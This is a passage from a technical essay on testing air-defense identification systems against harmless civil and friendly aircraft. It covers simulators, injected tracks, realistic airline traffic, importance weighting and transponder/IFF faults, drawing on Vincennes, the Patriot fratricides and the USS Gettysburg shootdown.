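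A crew will recognize a scenario that reproduces the flight of 3 July 1988 to the second, and a developer can tune software to it. Varying each condition over a range helps, as does combining conditions in ways that no accident has yet produced. The 15 conditions in the table make 105 different pairs and 455 groups of three. One pair puts the Tornado's silent transponder on a friendly aircraft near a launcher that is pointing the wrong way. Testers can run most combinations in software, then have a crew run the ones that cause trouble. They can also keep some combinations from the developers until the final test.

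The Defense Science Board's full report, in a passage that Hawley quotes, called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", so the crew should not know which condition is coming, or whether one is coming at all.

Combining known conditions only covers those that investigators identified, and investigators can miss some. Fogarty had neither the airliner's flight recorders nor its wreckage, and Iran's civil investigators left out the military command. Records of near misses and training exercises can supply some of the missing conditions. Mode 4 had been failing in exercises long before the Tornado's crew flew home without a working Mode 4 reply, so exercise records included that condition before any accident report did.

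## Choosing between live aircraft, simulators and injected tracks

After listing the test conditions, a tester has to choose how to represent the harmless aircraft. They can be real aircraft flying past a real radar, or they can exist only in software, with or without a crew watching the screens. A computer can also feed simulated aircraft into real air-defense equipment as if the equipment's own sensors had detected them, which testers call injecting tracks. The choice determines which errors can appear. For example, a real hill can't hide an airliner that exists only as a list of positions in a file.

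### Live flights

Tests with real aircraft include effects that are hard to model. The radar echo fluctuates as the aircraft turns, the wing blocks the transponder's antenna for a few seconds, and rain and other radio signals interfere. With real aircraft, unlike in a simulation, the tester doesn't need to know beforehand which of these effects matter.

Testing with live aircraft takes a lot of flying. In the example sector, where each flight lasts about 15 minutes, matching the 2003 ratio of 4,000 harmless flights per enemy missile would take 1,000 flying hours for each missile. The Army also no longer has its own fighter aircraft to play the enemy in air-defense tests and needs the other services to provide them, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the March 2026 annual report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. Modern weapons also need more airspace than the test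 ranges have.

Live firings include no civil traffic. Range controllers clear the airspace before a launch because an interceptor can miss, break up or home in on the wrong object, and falling wreckage is a hazard. In November 2005, a Patriot battery at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico fired two missiles at one target, then a third because of a false signal that a launch had failed. All three missed, according to DOT&E's 2005 review of Patriot, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*. In May 2007, a new Patriot missile broke apart about three seconds after launch, according to DOT&E's 2007 review under the same title.

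The battery then sees only its target and perhaps a few test aircraft, so the crew can assume that any unexpected track is the target. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) reports a successful test at White Sands on 2 October 2025. Such a result is evidence that the command system can direct a missile, but it doesn't show how the system would treat an airliner.

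Testers can use real civil traffic by placing the radar within sight of a busy airport and disconnecting the launchers. Army testers did something similar when they flew a helicopter radar-warning receiver near Los Angeles to expose it to a crowded mix of signals, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). However, testers cannot ask an airliner to leave its route, and aviation authorities can restrict what the equipment transmits. In late 2008, the Army could not test Patriot's Mode 5 interrogator because the Federal Aviation Administration was concerned about its ability to send Mode S signals, which civil aircraft use. The problem was resolved by disabling that ability, according to DOT&E's 2009 review of Patriot.

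### Simulators and injected tracks

A crewed simulator puts real operators at a replica of the control station. It is the cheapest way to study what people do under time pressure, including what they say to each other and which screens they ignore. However, the radar is simulated, and scenarios can't run faster than real time because the crew has to respond to them.

Without a crew, the simulation can run as fast as the computer allows. At 50 times real speed, a 67-hour run with a single enemy missile takes 80 minutes, so a tester can try hundreds of variations in a few weeks. But a fixed rule, such as "accept the computer's recommendation after eight seconds", must replace the operator, so testers cannot learn whether a person would have questioned the recommendation. The simulation also contains only the faults that somebody thought to program.

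Injection sends simulated aircraft through the real computers, software and displays, usually with a real crew. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing. How much it tests depends on where the simulated data enter. If a simulator feeds radio signals to the receiver, the radar's processing has to find the airliner and build a track, and it may fail. If the simulator supplies finished tracks, the airliner's track can't drop out, jump to a neighboring aircraft or appear twice unless the tester scripts it. Testers interested in harmless aircraft should therefore inject as early in the processing chain as the equipment allows. Late injection also understates the radar's workload, because the radar spends no time following finished tracks.

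Injecting tracks into several radars at once requires careful timing. An airliner at 800 km/h covers 222 meters a second, so if two simulators' clocks differ by five seconds, the radars will show it in two places 1.1 km apart. The crew may then see two aircraft, and the tester may blame the correlation software for a fault in the test setup. A crew fighting an injected raid near a real airport may also have real airliners on the screen, so testers have to disconnect the launchers and keep the false tracks off any network that operational units use.

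| Setting | Represents well | Leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live flights | Real echoes, replies, terrain and interference | Dense traffic, faults on demand, civil flights near a firing | Aircraft, flying hours, range time |
| Crewed simulator | Displays, workload, conversation, hesitation | The real radar | Qualified crews, hour for hour |
| Fully simulated traffic | Many combinations, very rare threats | Human judgment, any fault nobody modeled | Building and checking the models |
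| Injected tracks | Real software and displays under a crowded sky | Everything ahead of the point of injection | Interfaces, checked models, equipment taken out of service |

### The record since 1983

The identification testbed of the early 1980s already mixed these methods. It had a central simulation in New Mexico, a crewed Patriot simulator in Texas and, according to Logicon, 18 workstations for people who played the rest of the air war. Some acted as headquarters or neighboring units and answered the crew on the radio in standard phrases. Others steered individual aircraft and could change their speed, height and IFF codes. The people playing pilots could therefore respond to the crew, which recorded traffic cannot do. Designers rehearsed each exercise to check that the script ran as specified, but a script can do so even if the radar model is wrong.

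In 2005, two years after the Patriot fratricides, DOT&E wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion, which is several batteries under one headquarters, required hardware-in-the-loop simulators that could load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". The office asked for one or two more simulators and for tests during large exercises with many kinds of aircraft. The Army had only one simulator for its operational test the next year and could test only one battery at a time, so the test could not show whether two batteries would treat the same simulated aircraft differently.

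The Army did buy a second simulator. According to DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS*, the test that ran from November 2009 to July 2010 was the first operational test with two synchronized simulators, which gave the battalion headquarters a combined air picture. DOT&E's 2006 review had recommended upgrading the simulators to model IFF, but in 2011 DOT&E still listed that recommendation as unmet, along with the one about large exercises. Eight years after Patriot shot down a Tornado that sent no usable IFF reply, the Army's main tool for putting friendly aircraft on Patriot's screens apparently could not reproduce that condition properly.

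Ground tests of Patriot revealed errors that missile firings did not. DOT&E reported that in ground trials in late 2008, Patriot misclassified some targets and engaged some that it should have left alone. DOT&E did not identify the targets. In April and June 2009, the Army fired missiles with the same software release and hit the target both times.

The Army's new command system, which links Patriot with other radars, had a better-rounded test from August 2021 to October 2022. Testers combined three missile firings, sustained live flying and accredited simulation, meaning simulation officially judged credible enough for a stated use. DOT&E judged the evidence adequate. In DOT&E's *FY 2023 Annual Report* (2024), its acting director describes how testers used accredited tools to inject digital scenes into live Patriot batteries and put the crews through a simulated full-scale war with simultaneous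 missile, cyber and electronic attacks. The description does not mention civil or friendly aircraft.

The next campaign, in November 2023, went worse. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)*, the Army connected one new radar to one command post and four simulated launchers for three days of simulation and four days of live flying without enemy interference. DOT&E found the campaign inadequate for judging the radar's effectiveness because the simulations of the radar were immature and unaccredited. The live flights could not make up for that because the Army had designed the test around the simulations.

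The March 2026 report describes the same trouble. The command system's follow-on test began late, in June 2025, because of problems with the tools meant to simulate a realistic threat. The program could not fix all of them, so DOT&E postponed its evaluation until at least early 2026, when it expected the Army to finish retesting. For another radar, the Sentinel A4, the Army relies on simulated air battles that, according to DOT&E's *Sentinel A4 Radar*, "cannot be replicated with real aircraft and threats". The program still had to get its simulation tools accredited.

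In a second assessment, from July to December 2024, the radar from the 2023 campaign produced enough data to assess its performance against aircraft and cruise missiles. But DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* reports that the office found the simulation's accreditation invalid for that test, so it could not draw conclusions about how well the radar works against ballistic missiles or survives anti-radiation missiles. Patriot misclassified friendly jets as these two types of missile in 2003. Testing whether the new radar repeats that mistake requires credible simulations of both missile types as well as of the jets.

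These reports are mostly about simulated threats. A simulation properly accredited for missile raids can still produce airliners that are far too easy to identify, so a tester should ask for a separate accreditation for benign traffic.

### Checking simulated traffic against real traffic

DOT&E calls for rigorous statistical comparison of simulations with physical tests but sets out no procedure. In a workable procedure for civil traffic, the tester first writes down what the simulation is for, such as estimating how often the system labels airliners hostile in good weather, and how large a difference from reality is acceptable. One sensible limit is the difference between two ordinary days on the real radar.

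The tester then sets up the real radar near a busy airport, with its launchers disconnected, and records every detection, track, interrogation and reply, along with the radar's settings and the weather. At 60 flights an hour, a day yields 1,440 flights. Air traffic control radar and the aircraft's own ADS-B reports provide a separate record of where each aircraft was. A few hired aircraft carrying satellite-navigation recorders help to catch errors in that record.

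Next, the tester replays the separately recorded flight paths through the model, with the same site, terrain, weather and settings. The tester should not replay the radar's own tracks, because they already contain its gaps and errors, and even a poor model would seem to reproduce them. Engineers may use some of the recorded days to adjust the model, but they should not see the others until the final comparison.

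That comparison covers four measures. The figures here are invented:

| Measure | Real radar | Model | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance at first track, aircraft below 1,000 m | 40 km | 60 km | Nearly five extra minutes to identify a private plane flying at 250 km/h |
| Broken tracks per hour | 6 | 2 | Two-thirds of the moments when an airliner may lose its label never happen |
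| Interrogations answered | 95% | 95% | None visible in the average |
| Aircraft shown as two tracks, per hour | 3 | 0 | The crew never meets a duplicate |

The third row can be misleading. If the model drops 5% of replies at random, it will produce three misses in a row about once in 8,000 tries. On a real radar, misses come in clusters, because a turning aircraft hides its antenna for several consecutive interrogations. A crew could see an airliner stop replying as it turns toward them, which the model would almost never show. Testers should therefore compare how long the silences last in the model and on the real radar, and sort every measure by distance, height and whether the aircraft was turning. Measuring correlation errors requires at least two real sensors watching the same sky, and testers should count separate aircraft merged into one track as well as single aircraft shown as two.

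Finally, the tester feeds the recorded sensor data and the model's output to the identification software and compares the labels flight by flight. Suppose that out of 1,440 flights, the software labels 40 "unknown" on the real data and 9 on the simulated data. The simulation then makes the system look better than it is, even if the four measures agree closely. A visible mismatch in detection range, on the other hand, can leave every label unchanged, in which case the tester can accept it.

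Ordinary traffic contains few emergency descents and perhaps no friendly fighters with Mode 5, so the tester has to borrow aircraft to fly a small number of these cases past the radar. Some cases are too dangerous to fly, and the accreditation should list them as unchecked. It should also name the radar software release it covers, because a new release can change the radar's detection range or how it handles missed replies, and the tester then has to repeat the comparison.

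## Building realistic civil air traffic

Simulated airliners that leave on time, keep to their routes and answer every call are the easiest aircraft for an air defense to recognize, so a low false-hostile rate in a test full of them means very little. Researchers who test tools for air traffic controllers have long had to simulate messier traffic. *Designing Scenarios for Controller-in-the-Loop Air Traffic Simulations*, by Kupfer, Mercer and colleagues, describes how a NASA team turned recordings of flights around Phoenix, Arizona, into scenarios for controllers in a simulator. One scenario had 338 flights, and the work took about three months.

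Air-defense testers can follow most of this procedure. The main difference is that controllers steer the aircraft in a scenario, while an air-defense crew watches aircraft that others steer, so testers need to keep some of the traffic that NASA removed.

Military simulations added civil traffic late. AFCEA's *Training System Models National Defense* describes how, around 2007, developers extended a US Air Force training simulation to cover the defense of American airspace. About 30,000 commercial flights crossed that airspace each day, and the first version of their traffic generator modeled 6,000. According to a later project summary on Inknowvation, written to promote a competing product, simulators for the F-35 fighter still represented civil aircraft too crudely for realistic training.

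### The example sector

The example sector has its shared airport in the middle. The average number of aircraft inside is the number entering per hour multiplied by the time each one stays, in hours:

60 flights an hour × 0.25 hours = 15 aircraft

The 15-minute stay is an average over very different kinds of flight. This mix, which is invented, produces it:

| Kind of flight | Flights an hour | Minutes inside | Tracks at any moment | Flights a day |
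|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline arrivals | 21 | 16 | 5.6 | 504 |
| Airline departures | 21 | 12 | 4.2 | 504 |
| Airliners passing over | 16 | 12 | 3.2 | 384 |
| Light aircraft without flight plans | 2 | 60 | 2.0 | 48 |
| Total | 60 | 15 on average | 15.0 | 1,440 |

Light aircraft make up 3% of the flights but 13% of the tracks, because they are slow. The 13% is close to their share of real American traffic. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) collected nine months of US radar data for *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*. American pilots set transponder code 1200 when they fly by sight without help from controllers. Aircraft using that code flew 2.9 million hours in the data, or 12% of the total, and aircraft using codes assigned by controllers flew 21.2 million.

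The number of aircraft also varies from moment to moment. If flights entered independently, the sector would hold between 8 and 22 aircraft about 95% of the time. Real traffic varies more, because airlines bunch their flights and fewer people fly at night. A night scenario with six flights an hour would have one or two tracks on the screen at a time, so an unexplained aircraft would stand out far more than at noon.

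### Choosing the hours and the recording

The NASA team searched recordings for the heaviest arrival rushes and chose two, one for each direction in which aircraft land at Phoenix. Air-defense testers should also cover both directions, because the wind can determine whether airliners descend toward the missile battery or away from it. They also need a day with thunderstorms and a quiet night, since an air defense can make mistakes even when traffic is light.

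The traffic recording should cover more airspace than the sector. NASA's files from one control center began just before that center's boundary, so some arrivals from the west would have appeared suddenly inside the test area. The team matched these records with the neighboring center's files and moved each aircraft back along its route. In the paper's example, the shift is 500 seconds of flying time, or 111 km for an airliner at 800 km/h. Recording an extra 100 km on every side of the example sector would avoid most of this work. An air-defense scenario should still include aircraft that appear suddenly for physical reasons, such as a takeoff or a climb from behind a hill.

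Most public recordings consist of ADS-B messages. OpenSky, a network of volunteers' receivers, gives researchers free access to such data. Strohmeier, Lenders and colleagues (2019), in *Classi-Fly*, used it to sort aircraft into categories by the way they move, and their account reveals several gaps:

- An aircraft that does not broadcast ADS-B is missing altogether. This affects many light aircraft and some military flights.
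- Coverage is dense in Europe and the United States but thin in Africa, because it depends on volunteers. If a flight starts or ends out of range, the recording has only part of it.
- About 15% of aircraft with transponders do not appear in public databases, often because their countries publish no register. The tester has the path but not the type or owner.
- Some identities are false. The US president's aircraft once broadcast the identity of an aircraft that did not exist.
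- OpenSky filters out errors and suspicious messages. This helps most researchers, but it makes the data cleaner than what an air defense would receive.

The rule for dividing the data into flights can introduce a further error. It ended a flight when no data were received from an aircraft below 2,500 meters for more than ten minutes, so a light aircraft that spent 15 minutes behind a ridge would be counted as two flights.

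Military and state aircraft are the hardest to judge from such a recording. The *Classi-Fly* data include 48,590 flights by 1,000 airliners but only 6,918 by 921 fighters. Fighters may fly less often or broadcast less often, and testers cannot tell which from the recording. They should therefore ask the air force for its movements at the shared airport. Classifying aircraft by their motion can fill in some missing types, but the method was right for just over 88% of aircraft, so a person should check any label that affects the test.

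Raw radar data fill many of the other gaps. Kochenderfer and colleagues chose them over a common feed of flight-plan traffic that updated once a minute, because an airliner travels 13 km in that time. Their radars updated every 5 or 12 seconds and also detected aircraft without transponders. But most such radars cannot measure the height of an aircraft that has no transponder, so the tester has to supply it.

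### Cleaning the recording

Airlines reuse flight numbers, sometimes on the same day, so the NASA team could not identify flights by call sign alone. Software filters cut one file from 4,542 aircraft to 75 arrivals, which the researchers then searched by hand for duplicates. They also corrected routes that their simulator could not read, because deleting an unknown waypoint could have taken an airliner off its planned route.

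Some of the things the team removed would be valuable in an air-defense test:

| NASA's choice for controllers | Choice for an air defense |
|---|---|
| Remove overflights that do not interact with the test traffic | Keep them, because the radar tracks them and the system has to label them |
| Reroute flights around military airspace | Keep the crossings, and run them with the airspace active and inactive |
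| Send arrivals along a standard route | Keep the path they actually flew, including the turns that controllers ordered |

The last row of this table reflects the difference between the two jobs. The recordings contained the results of real controllers' instructions, such as a detour to delay an arrival. NASA did not try to preserve those instructions, because the controllers in the simulator were supposed to give their own. An air-defense crew gives airliners no such instructions, so if the tester removes the detours, the crew will never see an airliner leave its published route and turn toward the battery for an ordinary reason.

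Testers who clean recorded traffic should keep the original file and log each deletion with a reason, because some odd tracks are real. A track that jumps 30 km in one second is a data fault, but an airliner that circles for 20 minutes may be waiting to land. Deleting every odd track would remove the irregularities that the recording was meant to supply.

### Generating the traffic that a recording lacks

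A recording captures air traffic as it happened on one day. Testers who want to simulate hundreds of different days, or include aircraft that the receivers missed, need software that generates flights.

A schedule-based generator takes a timetable or a set of flight plans and flies each aircraft along its route, using a model of how that type of aircraft climbs and turns. A tester can double the traffic or close a corridor in minutes. The generator is weakest near airports, where controllers constantly turn and slow aircraft to keep them apart. *DiTSG* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulators of this kind have trouble reproducing those interventions.

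Statistical trajectory models use recorded motion instead of plans. The models that Kochenderfer and colleagues built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory repeatedly draw an aircraft's next climb rate, turn rate and acceleration at random, using probabilities estimated from radar tracks. These probabilities depend on conditions such as the aircraft's current motion, its height and the class of airspace. The laboratory's *Airspace-Encounter-Models/em-model-manned-bayes* repository has free scripts that generate simulated tracks of this kind.

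These models suit light aircraft, which wander. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) argue in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* that aircraft on code 1200 fly much like those without transponders and can stand in for them. This does not hold for most balloons, gliders and ultralights. The models also have no airports or airways, so a generated airliner would not line up with a runway. They are designed for roughly the last minute before two aircraft pass each other, but a light aircraft stays in the example sector for an hour. A tester who extends a track that long has to check that it does not run into a hillside.

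Drawing flights one at a time can also produce two aircraft that reach the runway together, which controllers would never allow, even though each flight may look plausible alone. Yoon and colleagues built a generative model that avoids this by producing all the aircraft in a scene at once. They trained it on a year of arrivals to one runway at Incheon airport in South Korea. A user gives the number of aircraft and the time until each one lands, and the model generates paths to match. In one scene, an aircraft took a longer route to keep its place in the landing order, much as Incheon's controllers arrange in practice.

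Aircraft broke the minimum separation in 0.1% of the generated scenes and in none of the real ones. The scenes last only two minutes, less than a seventh of the average time an aircraft spends in the example sector. They contain only arrivals and no transponder data. The researchers plan to generate whole flights next. For now, an air-defense tester could use the model to vary the final approach.

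| Source | Strength | Weakness | Use in the example sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | Real detours, delays and bunching | One day only; aircraft without ADS-B may be missing | Most airline traffic |
| Schedule-based generator | Easy to change the amount and timing of traffic | Aircraft follow their plans too closely | Higher traffic levels, closed corridors |
| Statistical model of single aircraft | Irregular flying by light aircraft | No airports; each flight ignores the others | The two light aircraft |
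| Model of whole scenes | Realistic spacing between arrivals | Two-minute scenes at one airport | Variations of the final approach |

If a scenario mixes replayed aircraft whose paths are slightly rough with generated ones whose paths are perfectly smooth, a crew or a learned classifier can tell the two apart by smoothness, which has nothing to do with identity. Testers should pass all the paths through the same model of the radar.

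### Flights that depart from routine

Late flights are so common that a scenario without them is unrealistic. According to EUROCONTROL (2026), the European air traffic organization, 21.8% of flights left more than 15 minutes late in February 2026 and 11.3% left more than 30 minutes late, so Iran Air 655's 27-minute delay would have been unremarkable. A scenario built from traffic recorded at dawn will have too few late flights for a summer afternoon. EUROCONTROL's *Data Snapshot #59 on better "first wave" performance* found that 89.5% of aircraft making their first flight of the day in 2025 left within 15 minutes of schedule. In the first week of July 2026, only 64% of all departures were punctual, according to EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing Week 27* (2026).

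Emergencies are rare. AirNav RadarBox, a flight-tracking service, records 77,000 to 81,000 flights a day, of which five to seven signal an emergency or alert by transponder code, or about one in 13,000. The usual code for a general emergency is 7700. These counts miss some emergencies, because a crew already talking to controllers may not set the code. Flightradar24's *Are flights squawking 7700 more often?* gives the example of the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug in the air and returned to the airport without setting 7700.

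Medical emergencies on board rarely change a flight's path. Duke Health's *New Study Reveals the Frequency of In-Flight Medical Emergencies* reports a medical emergency on one in 212 flights in 2022 and 2023. Of these emergencies, 1.7% caused a diversion, or about one medical diversion per 12,500 flights. Bad weather and technical faults also cause diversions, so the total rate is higher.

The other departures from routine are harder to count. Weather caused 55% of en-route flow-control delay in one week of July 2026, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2026* (2026), but this figure covers flights that waited, not those that flew around a storm. A tester can count detours by comparing flown paths with flight plans on a stormy day. Survey and ambulance flights vary so much from place to place that it is best to ask local operators. Position recordings don't show unanswered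 radio calls. Pilots set transponder code 7600 to signal a radio failure, but only if they have noticed it, and pilots who are on another frequency have no reason to set it.

In the example sector, 1,392 of the 1,440 daily flights are airliners, which gives these numbers:

| Departure from routine | Expected number | How to build it from a recorded flight |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 minutes late | About 300 a day | Shift the whole flight in time and find it a free runway slot |
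| Diversion for illness | One every nine days | Turn the aircraft toward the sector's airport partway through an overflight |
| Emergency or alert code | One every nine days | Change the code, with and without a rapid descent |
| Detour around weather | Count from stormy days | Bend the path around the storm and move nearby flights too |
| Survey flight | Ask local operators | Fly parallel lines back and forth at constant height |
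| Ambulance flight | Ask local operators | Fly a helicopter low and direct, at short notice |
| Light aircraft without a flight plan | Two at any moment | Draw a path from a statistical model |
| Unanswered radio call | Unknown | Leave the path alone and have the pilot not respond |

Real examples are available for some of these. *Reference datasets for in-flight emergency situations* (2020), which accompanies a paper by Olive, Tanner and colleagues, contains flights that set code 7700 between January 2018 and January 2020. The documentation for traffic-viz, a flight-data analysis project, shows how to select those that diverted or returned to their origin. Testers can move these paths to the example sector after checking that the aircraft would still clear the terrain and line up with the runway.

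Changing one flight in a scenario usually requires changing the flights near it. In Flightradar24's *Squawking 7700*, a controller recalls an Airbus with a sick passenger flying into a rush of departures. Controllers turned perhaps eight to ten other aircraft slightly to let it through. If a scenario changes only the Airbus, the crew will see it pass dangerously close to airliners that do not react, which looks far stranger than a real emergency. Testers should also run each edited flight through a flight simulator to confirm that the aircraft could fly it. *Synthetic Aircraft Trajectory Generation Using Time-Based VQ-VAE* (2025) used an open-source simulator to check its generated flights this way.

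### Checking the scenario with controllers

The NASA team rehearsed its scenarios for several full days, first among researchers and then with two recently retired Phoenix controllers. Some regional jets in the recordings could not fly the satellite-navigation routes the simulation required, so the team replaced them with a similar type.

The rehearsals also uncovered software errors. Some aircraft descended far too early and then climbed back to cruising altitude. Others, bound for Albuquerque, descended to about 1,600 feet and kept flying indefinitely because the software had confused the airport with a radio beacon of the same name. In an air-defense test, these bugs would produce airliners flying low for no apparent reason. If the system classified one as hostile, the tester would record an error that no real flight could have caused.

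Controllers who work the real airspace should watch the air-defense scenario and mark every flight that looks wrong. The tester then has to remove the flights that are impossible and keep those that are just unusual. A stricter check is to show the controllers 20 short clips, half recorded and half generated, and ask which are which. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the generated traffic differs noticeably from the recorded traffic.

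As in the 1980s testbed, people have to play the pilots and the civil control center so that the crew can talk to them. When the traffic is replayed from recordings, the people playing pilots also have to be able to take over a recorded aircraft and fly it from its current position.

Crews remember scenarios they have already run, so the NASA team gave flights new call signs between runs and, in the training versions, shifted some start times slightly. The controllers still improved, so the team added six flights to one arrival rush and five to the other. In an air-defense test, the new call signs must also go into the flight plans and the airline schedule. Otherwise, every airliner will be missing from the schedule, as the Vincennes crew mistakenly thought Iran Air 655 was.

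### Realistic frequencies and oversampling

At realistic rates, a two-hour run in the example sector has about a 1% chance of including an emergency code. To test how the system handles emergencies, testers must oversample them, adding far more than occur in real life. The overall false-hostile rate then no longer describes real traffic.

Weighting corrects this. Each test flight counts in proportion to how common its kind is:

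weight = share of real flights of this kind ÷ share of test flights of this kind

The tester adds up the weights of all the benign flights that the system declared hostile and divides by the total number of benign test flights. This method is called importance sampling. Kochenderfer and colleagues recommend it for testing collision-avoidance systems because most randomly drawn encounters pass at a safe distance, and simulating them wastes computing time. In their example, 95% of simulated encounters would pass within 500 feet horizontally, and the weights would correct for the excess of close encounters.

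Suppose a test has 2,000 benign flights, 100 of which set an emergency code, and the system declares 20 of the 100 emergencies and 2 of the 1,900 ordinary flights hostile. The raw false-hostile rate is 22 out of 2,000, or 1.1%. But only one real flight in 13,000 sets such a code, compared with one in 20 in the test, so each emergency gets a weight of about 0.0015 and each ordinary flight about 1.05. The weighted rate is 0.11%. In the example sector, that means about three false-hostile declarations every two days, including one of an emergency flight about every 45 days.

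A test report should still give the 20% figure. An airliner in an emergency has a one in five chance of being declared hostile, and the weighted rate almost completely hides this. The weighted rate is also uncertain because the test produced only two errors among ordinary flights. The true error rate for those flights could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.4%, and adding more emergencies would not narrow that range.

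Weights can also mislead when a tester treats related events as independent. A thunderstorm delays some flights, turns others off their routes and diverts a few, all in the same hour. If the tester multiplies the separate rates of these events, the combination will seem much rarer than it is and get too small a weight. It is better to weight the entire run by how often such stormy hours occur. Weighting also cannot make up for a kind of flight that the test left out.

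Reweighting the results cannot correct for how people respond to oversampled traffic. If one in every 20 flights has an emergency, a crew watching 15 tracks would see one more than half the time. The crew might start ignoring the emergency code or distrusting all the traffic. Heavily oversampled runs should therefore be kept to simulations without a crew, and crewed runs should contain only one or two unusual flights at unpredictable times.

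When nobody knows how common an event is, as with unanswered radio calls, the tester can report the result for several possible rates. For example, if the system declares 20% of silent civil aircraft hostile, those errors add 0.2 percentage points to the false-hostile rate when one flight in 100 fails to answer, and 0.02 points when one in 1,000 does.

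## Adding transponder and identification-friend-or-foe faults

The example sector now has late, diverted and wandering flights, but all of their transponders work and the battery reads every reply correctly. In practice, both the transponders and the battery's interrogator can fail. A test that breaks only the transponders shows how a system treats one silent airliner on an otherwise normal screen, but not what happens when the interrogator fails and every aircraft appears silent at once. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had faults in its identification equipment when it shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024, and the sailors at the consoles did not know about them.

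### How a reply reaches the screen

An interrogator sends a short coded question on one radio frequency (1030 MHz), and the transponder answers on another (1090 MHz). The delay gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × (delay − 3 microseconds) ÷ 2

A transponder takes a fixed 3 microseconds to respond. Including that delay, the reply from an airliner 100 km away arrives 670 microseconds after the question. The timing gives the range and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing, so a reply has its own position, separate from the radar echo's. The computer has to attach the reply to a nearby track before the display can show a code beside the aircraft.

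In the encrypted modes, the interrogation itself is encrypted, and a transponder that can't authenticate it doesn't reply, so that an enemy can't trigger replies. Mismatched keys therefore look the same on the screen as a dead transponder.

### Faults in the aircraft

A transponder that sends no reply may have failed, or the pilot may have left it in standby. Scenario designers should vary when the silence begins. If an airliner is silent from first detection, the system never has a code to match with a flight plan. If it falls silent after ten minutes, the system has already labeled it, and the scenario tests whether the system keeps that label.

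The cause of an identification failure determines how many aircraft it affects. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an early report that the Tornado shot down that year had a beacon unable to communicate with the air-defense system. The British board of inquiry later thought a power failure more likely. A power failure would have affected only that jet on that flight, but incompatible equipment would have affected every jet of that type on every flight.

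A wrong transponder code is usually a pilot's entry mistake. Each of the code's four digits runs from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 codes. The mistaken code can be unassigned, so the airliner matches no flight plan, or it can belong to another flight, so two aircraft share one identity. Testers should script both cases, because software that handles an unknown code well may still handle a duplicate badly.

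Expired encryption keys tend to affect several aircraft together. If a squadron's ground crew loads the previous period's keys, all four jets in a formation stop answering Mode 5 at the changeover but still answer Mode 3. Mode 5 also requires the interrogator and transponder clocks to agree, so a drifting clock on one aircraft has the same effect on that aircraft alone.

A blocked antenna silences a turning aircraft for several interrogations in a row, so the simulation should calculate the gaps from the aircraft's attitude.

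### Faults in the air defense

Transponder replies can overlap when aircraft are at similar distances from the battery, and the effect depends on the defender's receiver. A Mode 3 reply lasts about 20 microseconds, in which radio waves travel 6 km. Because the signal goes out and back, replies from two aircraft in the same beam will overlap if their distances from the battery differ by less than 3 km. This can happen when two airliners cross 300 meters apart in altitude, and it happens constantly with a formation of fighters. The receiver may drop both replies or decode a code that neither aircraft sent. Mode S avoids most of the problem by interrogating one aircraft at a time.

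Displays usually hold the last reply for a few seconds so that the symbol doesn't flicker. If the software fails to clear it, the reply becomes stale. After 30 seconds, an airliner flying at 800 km/h will be 6.7 km past the position where it replied, and anything that flies into the old position may pick up the airliner's identity.

The computer can also assign a fresh reply to the wrong aircraft, as apparently happened with Iran Air 655. Testers should check whether a fighter's military reply can make an airliner look like a fighter, and whether an airliner's civil reply can protect a cruise missile flying near it.

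A faulty interrogator may stop working, miss replies from one direction, report the wrong bearing or hold expired keys. Expired keys are particularly deceptive because every airliner still answers in Mode 3, so the equipment seems to work, but every friendly military aircraft has lost its best proof of identity.

| Fault | Where it lies | What the system shows | Tracks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
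| No reply | Aircraft | A radar track with no code | Usually one |
| Wrong code | Aircraft | No matching flight plan, or two flights with one code | One or two |
| Expired keys | Aircraft | Mode 3 replies but no Mode 5 | Often a whole formation |
| Blocked antenna | Aircraft | Replies that stop in a turn and return | One, for seconds |
| Overlapping replies | Between aircraft and receiver | Missing or invented codes | Two or more close together |
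| Stale reply | Air defense | A code at an old position | Any, including a newcomer |
| Reply on the wrong track | Air defense | A valid code beside the wrong aircraft | Two |
| Faulty interrogator | Air defense | Silence, or silence in one sector or mode | All, or all in that sector or mode |

The last column suggests how software could detect a failure of its own interrogator. Suppose 15 aircraft should be replying and each has an independent 1% chance of being silent. Three or more will be silent at the same time at about one moment in 2,400. If the interrogator is out of order 1% of the time, it is about 24 times more likely to be the cause of three or more silent aircraft than separate transponder failures are. With only a single track in the sector, as can happen at night, the two explanations are equally likely, and the track could also be a missile, which would not reply either.

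A system should warn its crew when many aircraft stop replying at the same time, and a test should record whether and how soon it does. When the sky is nearly empty, the system needs another check, such as a fixed transponder at a known position, which ground radars commonly interrogate. If the real battery has one, the scenario should include it.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser fired missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18F Super Hornets as they came in to land, and destroyed one. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes it at length.

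The Gettysburg ran air defense for the carrier strike group but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Navy had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refueling ships. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and the sailors on watch did not understand when the jets would leave or return.

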